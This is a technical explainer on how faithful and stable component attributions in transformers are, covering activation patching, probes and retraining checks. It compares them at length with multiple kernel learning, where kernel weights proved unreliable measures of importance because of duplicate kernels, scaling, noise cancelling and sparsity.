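# How stable and faithful are layer-by-layer attributions of a neural network's decisions?

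## Attribution, faithfulness and stability: the basic terms

A layer-by-layer attribution scores how much each component of a neural network contributed to one of the network's outputs. A component can be a whole layer, a block inside a layer, a single neuron, or an edge, which is a connection that carries one component's output to another. Faithfulness is how closely an attribution matches what the network does when someone changes its components. Stability is how little the attribution changes when someone repeats the study with different data, wording or settings, or with a newly trained copy of the network.

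### The transformer as a sum of components

Most recent work of this kind concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

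Between the input and the logits, the model keeps one vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream, and much later work has adopted this description.

Each layer adds to the stream in two steps. Its attention heads go first, side by side. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. Attention heads therefore move information from word to word. The layer's MLP, a small conventional neural network, then processes the vector at each position separately and adds its own output. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the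 vector, and a matrix called the unembedding converts it to logits. At any position, then:

final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model and still a common test bed, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Its final vector is therefore the sum of 156 terms plus the embedding. The unembedding holds one vector per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final vector. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, each logit is the sum of one contribution from each component. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats this additive structure as what makes component-level analysis possible.

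The shares in this split add up exactly only if the analyst holds the normalisation factor fixed, because that factor depends on the whole vector. More seriously, the terms depend on one another. A head in layer 9 computes its output from a stream that already contains everything layers 1 to 8 added, so changing an early term also changes the later ones. The sum correctly describes the arithmetic in the last step, but it does not show what caused each term to have the value it did.

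### What people use attributions for

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups component attribution with feature attribution, which scores the parts of the input, and data attribution, which scores the training examples. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) gives the most exact definition of component attribution. It fixes one input and gives each component a weight. The weights are used to predict the model's output after some components are ablated, meaning overwritten with zeros or another stand-in. The predicted output is a constant plus the weights of the components left alone. An experiment can therefore show that an attribution is wrong. Many other methods produce scores without making such a prediction.

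Attribution scores can help researchers find a mechanism. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to pick a name to complete a sentence. Scores can also guide edits to a model. Shah and colleagues used their scores to choose which components to ablate so that a classifier would stop making certain errors or "forget" a whole class of images. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compares a language model's scores before and after someone changes a fact in it, to see what the edit did. Engineers can also use scores to decide which components to prune to make a model smaller.

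Auditing is the most demanding use because an auditor who trusts a wrong attribution may get no sign of the error, whereas an engineer who prunes the wrong heads will see the accuracy drop. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists monitoring AI systems for "potentially unsafe cognition" among the field's applications. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) warn that unstable results could create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

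### Two test tasks and the logit difference

Two small tasks recur in this literature. One, from Wang and colleagues, is indirect object identification. The model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 of these sentences.

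*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduces the greater-than task. The model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Many answers are right, so the usual measure is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 percentage points on this measure over 10,000 sentences.

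To find the components behind such a behaviour, researchers compare a clean prompt, which contains the information that determines the right answer, with a corrupted prompt, which is otherwise the same but lacks that information. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) corrupt the name task by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. In the greater-than task, they change the last two digits of the start year to "01", so that low numbers are no longer ruled out.

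The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the scores measure. With "Sally" in place of "John", both prompts still call for a name, so a component that only makes all names more likely gets no credit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other corruptions of the same sentence, each of which picks out a different property. For example, swapping which name occurs twice isolates the identity and position of the right answer, while changing every name is broad enough to find all the relevant components.

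The standard measure for the name task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. The following invented example uses a difference of about that size, and head A is one of the model's attention heads.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
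|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted prompt | 13.1 | 13.0 | 0.1 |
| Clean prompt, with head A's output copied from the corrupted run | 14.5 | 11.6 | 2.9 |

A logit difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John", because the ratio of their probabilities is e raised to that difference. The corruption lowers the difference by 3.4. Swapping only head A's output, which is called activation patching, lowers it by 0.6, a little under a fifth as much.

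Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it fits the additive structure of the model. A component that adds 2 to the difference adds 2 whatever the other components have done, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. A known weakness is that when a patch into the corrupted run simply damages the model, the wrong answer's logit may fall, which raises the difference as if the patch had helped. Looking at the two logits separately guards against this.

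### What a component writes, what depends on it, and what it holds

"How much did head A contribute?" can mean three different things, and the answers need not agree.

Head A's contribution can mean the amount that the head itself adds directly to the output. If head A adds 1.5 to the logit difference in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run, its direct contribution has dropped by 1.4.

It can also mean how much the result would change without head A's normal output. In the table that number is 0.6. The missing 0.8 came from later heads, which received a different residual stream and partly made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small, which take over copying the name only after someone ablates the heads that usually do it. The effect of removing a head can also exceed its direct share. Another group of heads in the same model influences the answer by steering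 later heads away from the repeated name, so adding up direct shares would greatly understate that group's influence.

The remaining meaning is what information head A holds. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a component's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't show the model uses it.

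Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in an image transformer they had trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the same patches, but replacing their activations could change the answer from one to two. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could recover three variables from a small transformer trained on sequences of brackets, but that the model used only one of them.

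Both of those are toy settings, but that is enough for a counterexample. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives a result closer to practice. It breaks down into features a probe for whether a language model represents a statement as true. The features that aligned best with the probe's weights were poor guides to behaviour. Selecting features by how they activate as well as by alignment flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone. So the probe contained some useful information, but its weights alone were not enough to identify which features mattered.

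### Faithfulness as agreement with interventions

The usual definition of faithfulness goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which calls an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. The paper argues for separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. The distinction matters for attributions because a simple account of what each layer does is easy to believe, whether or not it is faithful.

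Researchers cannot inspect a network's "reasoning process" directly and compare it with the attribution scores, so in practice they change components, observe the output, and check whether the attribution agrees. Shah and colleagues ablate random sets of components that were not used to fit the scores, then compute the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. The check is coarser for a circuit, a small set of components and edges said to carry out a behaviour. Hanna and colleagues (2024) feed corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit and measure how much of the original performance remains.

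By this definition, the same scores can pass one test and fail another. For example, an attribution might predict the effect of zeroing a head very well but the effect of patching it badly. Shah and colleagues point out that ablation pushes the network into a state it may never reach in normal use, rather than simply removing a component. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment. A claim of faithfulness is therefore incomplete without the intervention, the prompts and the measure used to test it.

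### Four kinds of stability

A researcher can repeat an attribution study in at least four ways.

The mildest change is to draw new data from the same source, such as another thousand name sentences from the same templates. Méloux and colleagues imitate this by resampling their original prompts 100 times, with repeats allowed, and running the whole analysis on each sample. If the scores differ a lot between samples, the original set was too small or the component's importance varies widely from prompt to prompt. In either case, more data makes the average more reliable.

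A different test is to rephrase the prompts while keeping the task the same. If the scores shift, that suggests they depended partly on the prompt template.

The researcher can also keep the data fixed and change the method's settings, such as whether to take the mean or the median over prompts, whether to replace activations with zeros or with corrupted activations, and what threshold to use for importance. If two defensible settings give different answers, more prompts may make each answer more precise without resolving the disagreement.

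The most drastic repetition is to retrain the same architecture on the same data from a different random starting point and check whether the same components appear. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so they can't be matched by number across models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, match each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of the other model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines one type of head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Across retrained copies, these heads formed at about the same point in training but in different places in the network. Whether that counts as stable depends on whether the claim was about a type of head or about a head at a specific location.

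An attribution method can have either stability or faithfulness without the other. A method that always gave the last layer the top score would be perfectly stable but worthless. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that repeated searches of the same models returned different sets of edges that performed the same function. Each set could pass a test of faithfulness, but it would be a mistake to call any one of them *the* mechanism.

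A similar problem arose in multiple kernel learning, an older method that trains a predictor on a weighted sum of kernels (functions that measure how similar two inputs are) and learns the weights at the same time. People often read a large weight as a sign of importance, but this often proved unreliable. The methods for transformers work differently, but they also produce one number per part, which is easy to read the same way. Do they avoid the faults that made kernel weights unreliable?

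## How multiple kernel learning assigns weights to kernels

### Predicting from similarity

The Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), is a common way to score the similarity of two inputs, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them and σ is a width the analyst picks. With σ = 1, identical inputs score 1, inputs at distance 1 score 0.61, and inputs at distance 3 score 0.01. The linear kernel is simpler and is just the dot product of the two inputs.

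Kernels can compare inputs that aren't lists of numbers. Cuturi (2009), in *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning*, gives the example of proteins, which a biologist can compare by 3D structure, amino-acid sequence or position in a network of interacting proteins. Each comparison needs its own kernel, which turns a set of n proteins into an n × n table of similarities. The learning algorithm works from that table alone. A similarity measure is a kernel only if it is symmetric and "positive definite", which in effect means that there is some way to describe each input numerically so that the similarity of two inputs equals the dot product of their descriptions. The space of these descriptions is the kernel's feature space.

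To make a prediction for a new input x, a kernel method compares it with the training examples x₁ to xₙ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

Training sets the coefficients αᵢ and the constant b. In a support vector machine (SVM), the classifier used in most multiple kernel learning (MKL), the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. The coefficients are zero for training examples that lie well on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. For the other examples, they are positive in one class and negative in the other.

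MKL replaces the single kernel with a weighted sum of m kernels:

K = Σⱼ βⱼ Kⱼ, with every βⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ βⱼ = 1

Each kernel might represent a type of data, a part of the brain or, in later work, a layer of a neural network. Putting the sum into the predictor gives

f(x) = Σⱼ βⱼ Σᵢ αᵢ kⱼ(xᵢ, x) + b

The output is therefore a sum of one term per kernel, much as a transformer's logit is a sum of one term per component. As in a transformer, the terms depend on one another. All the kernels share the same αᵢ, so changing one weight and retraining the SVM can change every term.

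### Learning the weights

An SVM balances two aims: few errors on the training data, and a simple solution. Let wⱼ be kernel j's part of the solution in its own feature space, and let the norm ‖wⱼ‖ be the size of that part. In a standard form of the problem, which Mourão-Miranda, Hussain and colleagues (2025) set out in *Elastic-Net Multiple Kernel Learning*, training minimises

½ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² / βⱼ + C × (training error)

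where C sets how much errors matter. Because of the division by βⱼ, a large part is expensive if its kernel has a small weight. The best weights depend on the solution and the best solution depends on the weights, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Give every kernel the weight 1/m.
2. Hold the weights fixed and train an ordinary SVM on the combined kernel.
3. Compute the norm of each kernel's part, ‖wⱼ‖ = βⱼ √(Σᵢ Σₗ αᵢ αₗ kⱼ(xᵢ, xₗ)), where i and l both run over the training examples.
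4. Set each weight to that kernel's share of the total, βⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ / (‖w₁‖ + … + ‖wₘ‖).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the weights stop changing.

Step 4 gives the weights that minimize the sum of ‖wⱼ‖²/βⱼ for the current norms. Suppose two kernels have norms 3 and 1. Equal weights give a sum of 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reduce it to 12 + 4 = 16, the minimum for weights that sum to 1.

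A kernel's final weight is the relative size of its part in the trained predictor. It doesn't measure how much worse the predictions would be without the kernel, because the algorithm never tests the predictor with a kernel removed.

### What the penalty does to the weights

With the weights from step 4, the first term of the objective becomes ½(Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖)², which is 8 in the example. This is the l1 penalty, which depends on the sum of the norms. The alternative uses the sum of their squares, and the two differ most for kernels whose contribution is close to zero. Raising a norm from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum of norms but only 0.00005 to half the sum of squares. Squaring the norms therefore barely penalizes small contributions, so nearly every kernel makes one. The l1 penalty grows at its full rate from zero, so a kernel stays at exactly zero unless using it reduces the training error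 by more than it increases the penalty.

The algorithm shows the same effect. Step 4 multiplies each kernel's weight by its score, which is the square root from step 3, divided by the weighted average score. If kernel A's score stayed 25% above kernel B's, weights that began at 50:50 would reach about 90:10 after ten rounds and 99:1 after twenty. In practice, the scores change as the SVM retrains. The process settles when all the kernels that still have weight share the same score and no kernel without weight has a higher one.

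*Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning* (Kloft, Brefeld and colleagues, 2010) generalises the limit on the weights to the lp penalty, Σⱼ βⱼᵖ ≤ 1. For a given solution, the best weights are proportional to ‖wⱼ‖^(2/(p + 1)). If one kernel's norm is 8 times another's, its weight is 8 times as large for p = 1 (the l1 case) and 4 times as large for p = 2 (usually called l2 MKL). As p goes to infinity, the weights become equal, which is equivalent to an ordinary SVM on the unweighted sum of the kernels. For any p above 1, every kernel that contributes to the solution keeps some weight.

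The elastic net mixes the two kinds of penalty. Tomioka and Suzuki (2010), in *Sparsity-accuracy trade-off in MKL*, penalize each kernel by (1 − λ)‖wⱼ‖ + (λ/2)‖wⱼ‖². Setting λ to 0 gives the l1 penalty, and setting it to 1 gives equal weights. Values in between can still set weights to zero, but usually fewer of them. Mourão-Miranda and colleagues compared l1 with the elastic net on scans of one person looking at pictures of faces and houses, using one kernel for each of 116 brain regions. The l1 method used 18 regions and the elastic net used 56, and both classified 97.2% of the scans correctly. The top three regions had 64% of the total weight under l1 and 44% under the elastic net.

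There is no best penalty for all data. Kloft and colleagues tried the range on three biological problems:

- To predict where in a cell a protein ends up, they combined 69 kernels, many of them near-duplicates. The l1 penalty clearly beat the plain sum, with an error of 8.2% against 11.9% on plant proteins.
- To find where genes start in DNA, they combined five kernels, and l1 did worst at every size of training set.
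- To reconstruct a network of yeast enzymes, they combined three kernels that carried different information. The plain sum scored 82.9 and l1 scored 75.1, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The amount of training data matters too. Tomioka and Suzuki used 1,760 kernels to tell pairs of objects apart in photographs. They found that equal weights could beat l1 by a wide margin with few training images, and that the gap shrank as they added more.

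These results concern prediction rather than finding the right kernels. *Sharp Convergence Rate and Support Consistency of Multiple Kernel Learning* (2011) proves that, when only a few kernels matter, the elastic net identifies them under milder conditions than l1 does.

### How the method developed

Lanckriet and colleagues started the field in 2004 by training an SVM and learning how to combine the kernels as a single convex problem. Any locally best solution was therefore also the best overall, but they used semidefinite programming, which was too slow for large datasets. An early application, *A statistical framework for genomic data fusion* (2004), combined several kinds of data on yeast to recognise ribosomal and membrane proteins.

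Most work over the next few years aimed to make training faster. Bach, Lanckriet and Jordan rewrote the problem in 2004 using the sum-of-norms penalty above. Sonnenburg and colleagues then solved it by running standard SVM software repeatedly, which made large-scale training possible by 2006. SimpleMKL, which Rakotomamonjy, Bach, Canu and Grandvalet published in 2008, updates the weights by gradient descent instead. It solves the same l1 problem as the five steps above, and researchers who wanted to interpret the weights often chose it.

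l1 MKL often predicted no better than the plain sum of the kernels, which motivated the lp penalties. Kloft and colleagues published the journal version of their work on these penalties in 2011, the same year as Gönen and Alpaydın's survey of MKL algorithms. In *Combining heterogeneous data sources for neuroimaging based diagnosis*, Donini, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) still warned that a simple average is hard to beat.

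### Reading the weights as importance

Researchers have reasons to learn sparse weights even if the plain sum predicts as well. Kloft and colleagues list ease of interpretation first, ahead of not having to compute irrelevant kernels. Donini and colleagues write more explicitly that the weights highlight the importance of each source of data, and they hope this will help to discover biomarkers of neurological and psychiatric disorders.

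Brain imaging was a natural place to try this. Schrouff, Monteiro and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding Anatomical or Functional Knowledge in Whole-Brain Multiple Kernel Learning Models*, used the same scans of one person looking at faces and houses. They divided the brain into 116 regions with a standard anatomical atlas and built a linear kernel from each region's voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. They also normalised the kernels so that large regions had no head start. SimpleMKL gave weight to only 14 regions and reached 98% accuracy, against 93% for an SVM on the whole brain. The left fusiform gyrus, part of an area known to respond to faces, ranked near the top. (Mourão-Miranda and colleagues' 18 regions came from the same program, atlas and scans, but with a different validation scheme.)

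Schrouff and colleagues checked this result in several ways:

- They shuffled the labels 100 times to confirm that the accuracy was better than chance.
- They trained the model repeatedly, each time leaving out a different part of the data, and compared each ranking of the regions with the average ranking. The mean cosine similarity was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is a fairly easy test, since the training sets overlapped heavily and each ranking was itself part of the average.
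- They repeated the analysis with two other atlases. Correlations between the resulting voxel weights ranged from 0.35 to 0.54. With the most detailed atlas, the model got every scan right without selecting the fusiform face area.
- They trained a classifier on the two fusiform regions alone, which got 99.5% right. So these regions hold enough information for the task, but that doesn't settle how much the 14-region model relied on them.

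They concluded that the method can find a subset of regions that carry predictive information, but cannot explain why a region has a high weight. The region's activity may differ between faces and houses, or it may only help the model cancel noise that the region shares with others. They recommended separate statistical tests to tell these cases apart.

Rondina, Filippone and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding post-stroke motor function from structural brain imaging*, were similarly cautious. They used a related method, Gaussian process regression, to predict arm and hand impairment in 50 stroke patients from 118 brain regions, and took each region's weight as its relevance. The top three weights were 0.0267, 0.0264 and 0.0262. The order of weights this close means little without error bars, and Rondina and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully assessed the uncertainty.

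Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Kernel Based Region Importance Learning for Neural Classification of Gait States*, drew much stronger conclusions from less data. They recorded brain activity from 64 scalp electrodes, in 13 groups, while two volunteers in a powered exoskeleton, one able-bodied and one with a spinal cord injury, imagined walking, turning left, turning right or stopping. SimpleMKL identified the intended movement 74.5% of the time for the able-bodied volunteer and 68.4% for the injured volunteer, where guessing would give 25%. The largest weight went to the midline fronto-central electrodes for the able-bodied volunteer and to the right fronto-central ones for the injured volunteer. They suggested that the injury's effects on the brain might explain the difference. With one person in each group, ordinary variation between people would explain it just as well,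 as they acknowledged.

They then followed the injured volunteer and a second able-bodied one over nine sessions in 30 days. The weights changed a lot at first and then settled, and those of the most important regions rose along with accuracy. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence of cortical plasticity, the brain reorganising as the volunteers learned to use the system. They noted that the regions fit what is known about the control of leg movements, and that a line fitted to the weights sloped upwards. However, they chose which regions to track by their high weights at the end of training, which makes an upward slope likely even if the weights only drift at random.

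The third kind of application combines sources of biological data. Speicher and Pfeifer (2018), in *An interpretable multiple kernel learning approach*, grouped patients with six types of cancer into possible subtypes, using DNA methylation, gene expression, gene copy numbers and microRNA. They clustered the features of each data type and built one kernel per cluster. Their method learns kernel weights without labels, by keeping similar patients close together, and then groups the patients.

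For each pair of patients in a group, Speicher and Pfeifer calculated the fraction of the pair's combined similarity that came from each kernel, βⱼKⱼ/K, and averaged it over the pairs to score the kernel's importance. A kernel with a large weight can therefore still get a low score for a group whose members are not especially similar by that measure. They presented the high-scoring features as explanations of the molecular basis of each subtype. To check robustness, they ran the procedure 50 times with different random seeds. The patient groups were highly reproducible for every cancer except one type of lung cancer, where the agreement between runs was about 0.85 out of 1. This check covered only the groups, and the feature scores could in principle differ between runs that produced the same groups.

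## Why kernel weights were poor measures of importance

In *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (2009), Zien, Krämer and colleagues rejected the usual reading of kernel weights, that each weight represents how well a set of features separates the classes compared with the other sets. *Automatic Diagnosis of Pathological Myopia from Heterogeneous Biomedical Data* (2013) later gave this same reading. Zien, Krämer and colleagues argued that MKL selects kernels much as older methods select single features, and so extends those methods' weaknesses to whole groups of features.

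The Lasso, the best known of the older methods, is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. If each kernel is a linear kernel on one feature, ‖wⱼ‖ is the absolute value of that feature's weight, and l1 MKL with a squared-error loss is equivalent to the Lasso. Most of the examples below therefore use single features to keep the arithmetic short.

### Duplicate kernels

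Suppose two kernels are identical, and the best predictor needs a part with norm 4 from the two together. Any split between them gives that predictor:

| Norms of the two parts | Sum of norms (l1) | Half the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |

The l1 penalty is the same in every row, so the training objective doesn't favour a 50:50 split over 100:0, and the result depends on the solver. The five-step algorithm in the previous section starts from equal weights and would keep these two kernels equal, but a different starting point could lead to any other split.

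Real kernels are rarely exact copies of each other. When two are nearly the same, noise in the data determines how the weight is split between them. In ordinary regression on two features with a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference between the two weights is about 14 times that of their sum. The l1 penalty doesn't stabilize the split while both weights are positive, because it depends only on their sum. A new sample from the same source can therefore move most of the weight from one feature to the other and barely change the predictions.

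This probably happened when Mourão-Miranda and colleagues predicted the ages of 102 people from brain scans. Both l1 and the elastic net gave the most weight to the left Heschl's gyrus, a region that processes sound. The elastic net gave it 2.63% of the weight and gave the matching region on the right 2.26%. Under l1, the left region got 11.87% and the right got at most 2.17%, since it wasn't in the top 15. Probably the two regions carry similar information and l1 mostly picked one, but the elastic net would also bring their weights closer together if one really were more informative.

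### Changes of scale

If a predictor adds 2 for every metre of a person's height, it adds 0.02 for every centimetre. The weight is a hundred times smaller, but the predictions are the same. As Zien and colleagues put it, an analyst can change a feature's supposed importance arbitrarily by changing its units, without changing the trained predictor. Kernel weights have the same problem. Doubling the features multiplies a linear kernel by four, so a quarter of the weight has the same effect.

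Scale matters even more if the analyst retrains. Features that are twice as large need weights half as large, so their kernel gets half the l1 penalty for the same contribution. The choice of units can then affect which kernels the predictor uses, as well as the size of their weights.

Normalising the kernels removes the most basic part of the problem, which is that they differ in size. Mourão-Miranda and colleagues divided each person's data for a region by its norm, because otherwise the kernel of a region with 4,802 voxels would tend to be about five times as large as that of a region with 951. But kernels of the same size can still differ in ways that affect their weights.

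Rätsch, Sonnenburg and Schäfer (2006), in *Learning Interpretable SVMs for Biological Sequence Classification*, encountered this problem when they trained an SVM to recognise a roundworm's splice sites, the points where a cell cuts a gene's transcript. They used one kernel for each length of DNA substring from 1 to 12 letters. Each kernel counted the positions at which two sequences had the same substring. Judging by the weights, lengths 12 and 6 were highly important. Rätsch and colleagues didn't believe the result for length 12, because lengths up to six were more biologically plausible.

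They blamed a mismatch between the kernels. Two different sequences rarely share 12 letters in the same place, so the 12-letter kernel makes each sequence similar to itself and to almost nothing else. Such a kernel lets an SVM fit each training example nearly separately, which may be why it received a large weight. Rescaling wouldn't have fixed this, because the kernels already gave similar scores for a sequence compared with itself. A sequence of 141 letters contains 130 substrings of length 12 and 141 of length 1. The problem wasn't visible in the classifier's accuracy either, since it ranked a random true site above a random decoy 99.67% of the time.

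### Weights that cancel noise

Haufe and colleagues pointed out another problem in a 2014 paper on brain imaging. Suppose feature x₁ is a signal plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise alone. The predictor x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The two weights are equal in size, although x₂ contains no signal. If MKL used one linear kernel per feature, each kernel would get half the weight. Kernel weights have no sign, so the minus sign, which is the only hint that x₂ plays a different role, would also be lost.

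*Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives a similar example involving head movement. One brain connection reflects both a person's cognitive ability and distortion from movement in the scanner, while a second reflects only the movement. A model can predict ability perfectly by combining the two, but its weights would suggest that both are strongly related to ability.

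These weights correctly describe the predictor, which depends on x₂. If the signal and the noise are independent and have equal variance, a linear predictor without x₂ could explain only half of the variance in the signal. But the weights don't show that the brain region measured by x₂ takes part in the task.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, tested how often this happens in practice, using recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient. They divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition. This gave them real noise, with its natural correlations, and a signal whose location they knew. They varied the number of electrodes with a signal from 2 to 38 and the strength of the signal from 1 to 8 times the noise.

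The results were better than the example above might suggest. Electrodes without a signal rarely ranked among the top ten, and sparse MKL made fewer such errors than an SVM. The errors occurred when the signal was weak and disappeared when it was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concluded that weights can sometimes stand in for the underlying signal, but that it is hard to tell whether they do in a particular dataset. The result shows that noise cancelling need not dominate the weights, but it doesn't justify ignoring noise cancelling, because real recordings of this kind include many weak signals and all the noise here came from one patient.

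### Zero weights

Sparse methods can give a weight of zero to a feature that predicts the target well. Suppose the target equals x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The Lasso gives x₂ a weight of zero because x₁ already predicts the target exactly. Yet x₂ alone would explain 81% of the variation in the target.

The Lasso can also give a feature a weight of zero when no other feature is correlated with it. For standardised features that are uncorrelated with one another, a penalty of λ reduces the size of each weight by λ, stopping at zero. A feature whose true weight is 0.15 gets a weight of 0.05 if λ is 0.1, and zero if λ is 0.2. The second weight is zero because of the strength of the penalty, which analysts usually choose to improve prediction.

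Zien and colleagues point out that a completely different subset of features may predict equally well. For example, Schrouff and colleagues' model with the most detailed brain atlas classified every scan correctly without the fusiform face area. A sparse solution shows that the selected kernels are enough for a certain level of accuracy, but not that the others are unimportant.

The selected kernels may not even predict especially well. *Self-weighted Multiple Kernel Learning for Graph-based Clustering and Semi-supervised Classification* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2018) lists badly assigned weights among the reasons MKL sometimes performs worse than a single kernel. In its clustering experiments, the best of 12 single kernels beat a learned combination of all 12 on two of six datasets. The comparison favours the single kernel because the researchers picked it after seeing the results, but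 the learned combination could have put all its weight on that kernel.

### When an l1 penalty finds the right kernels

*Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning* (Bach, 2007) showed that whether l1 MKL finds the relevant kernels, given enough data, depends on how strongly they correlate with the irrelevant ones.

For groups of features, let J be the set of relevant groups, and let u contain their true weight vectors, each scaled to length 1 and stacked into one long vector. If the method penalises all groups equally, it finds the right groups when every irrelevant group i satisfies

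‖Cov(xᵢ, x_J) Cov(x_J, x_J)⁻¹ u‖ < 1

The formula is simpler for single, standardised features. If the relevant features are uncorrelated with one another and have positive weights, the left side is the sum of the irrelevant feature's correlations with them. For example, if an irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two relevant features, the sum is 1.2 and the condition fails.

The Lasso goes wrong here because its penalty makes the weights of both relevant features slightly too small, which leaves part of each effect unexplained. Each relevant feature then has a covariance of λ with the remaining error. The irrelevant feature is correlated with part of both unexplained effects, so its covariance with the error is 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. A feature keeps a zero weight only if this covariance is at most λ, so the irrelevant one enters the model. More data allows a smaller λ, but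 the covariance is still 1.2 times λ.

Bach proved that if the left side is above 1 for any irrelevant group, no penalty strength will recover both the right groups and the right weights, however much data there is. The case of exactly 1 is more delicate. He called the result for groups "rather disappointing" for anyone who wants to use the method for selection. An analyst can't check the condition directly, because it depends on which groups are relevant. Bach also extended the analysis from groups of features to kernels with infinitely many features.

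Bach's remedy is to give the groups different penalties. The analyst first fits a model without the l1 penalty, then penalises each group more heavily the smaller its weights were in that fit. In the example, the first fit might give weights of 1, 1 and 0.05. Penalties in inverse proportion would be λ, λ and 20λ, so the irrelevant feature's 1.2λ would fall far below the 20λ needed to bring it in. With these adaptive penalties, the method finds the right kernels even where the original condition fails. The guarantee requires the amount of data to grow while the number of groups stays fixed. For groups of features, it also rules out exact duplicates, because the relevant weights would then not be uniquely defined.

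Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove a more general limit in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*. They call an algorithm stable if removing one training example hardly changes its error on any input. No sparse algorithm, including the Lasso, is stable in this sense, whereas regression with a squared penalty is stable but not sparse. For example, if two features are the same in every training example but one, that example can decide which of the two a sparse method keeps. Removing it can then change the prediction for a new input where the features differ. A squared penalty would share the weight between the features, so one example would have much less effect.

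This is a worst-case result about predictions, so it doesn't imply that the weights will be unstable in any given dataset. But it does mean that sparsity, which researchers wanted because it made models easier to interpret, rules out a standard guarantee of stability.

### Two rankings of the same brain scans

Mourão-Miranda and colleagues also compared the penalties on structural brain scans from 50 people with dementia and 50 healthy people of similar age. They used the same 116 regions as for faces and houses and trained l1 MKL, elastic-net MKL and an SVM on the plain sum of the kernels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two groups' accuracies.

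| Method | Regions used | Balanced accuracy | Top region | Weight of the left amygdala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 MKL | 67 | 66% | Left amygdala (18.99%) | 18.99% |
| Elastic-net MKL | 116 | 71% | Right hippocampus (4.28%) | At most 1.14% |
| Plain sum | 116 | 75% | None | 0.86%, like every region |

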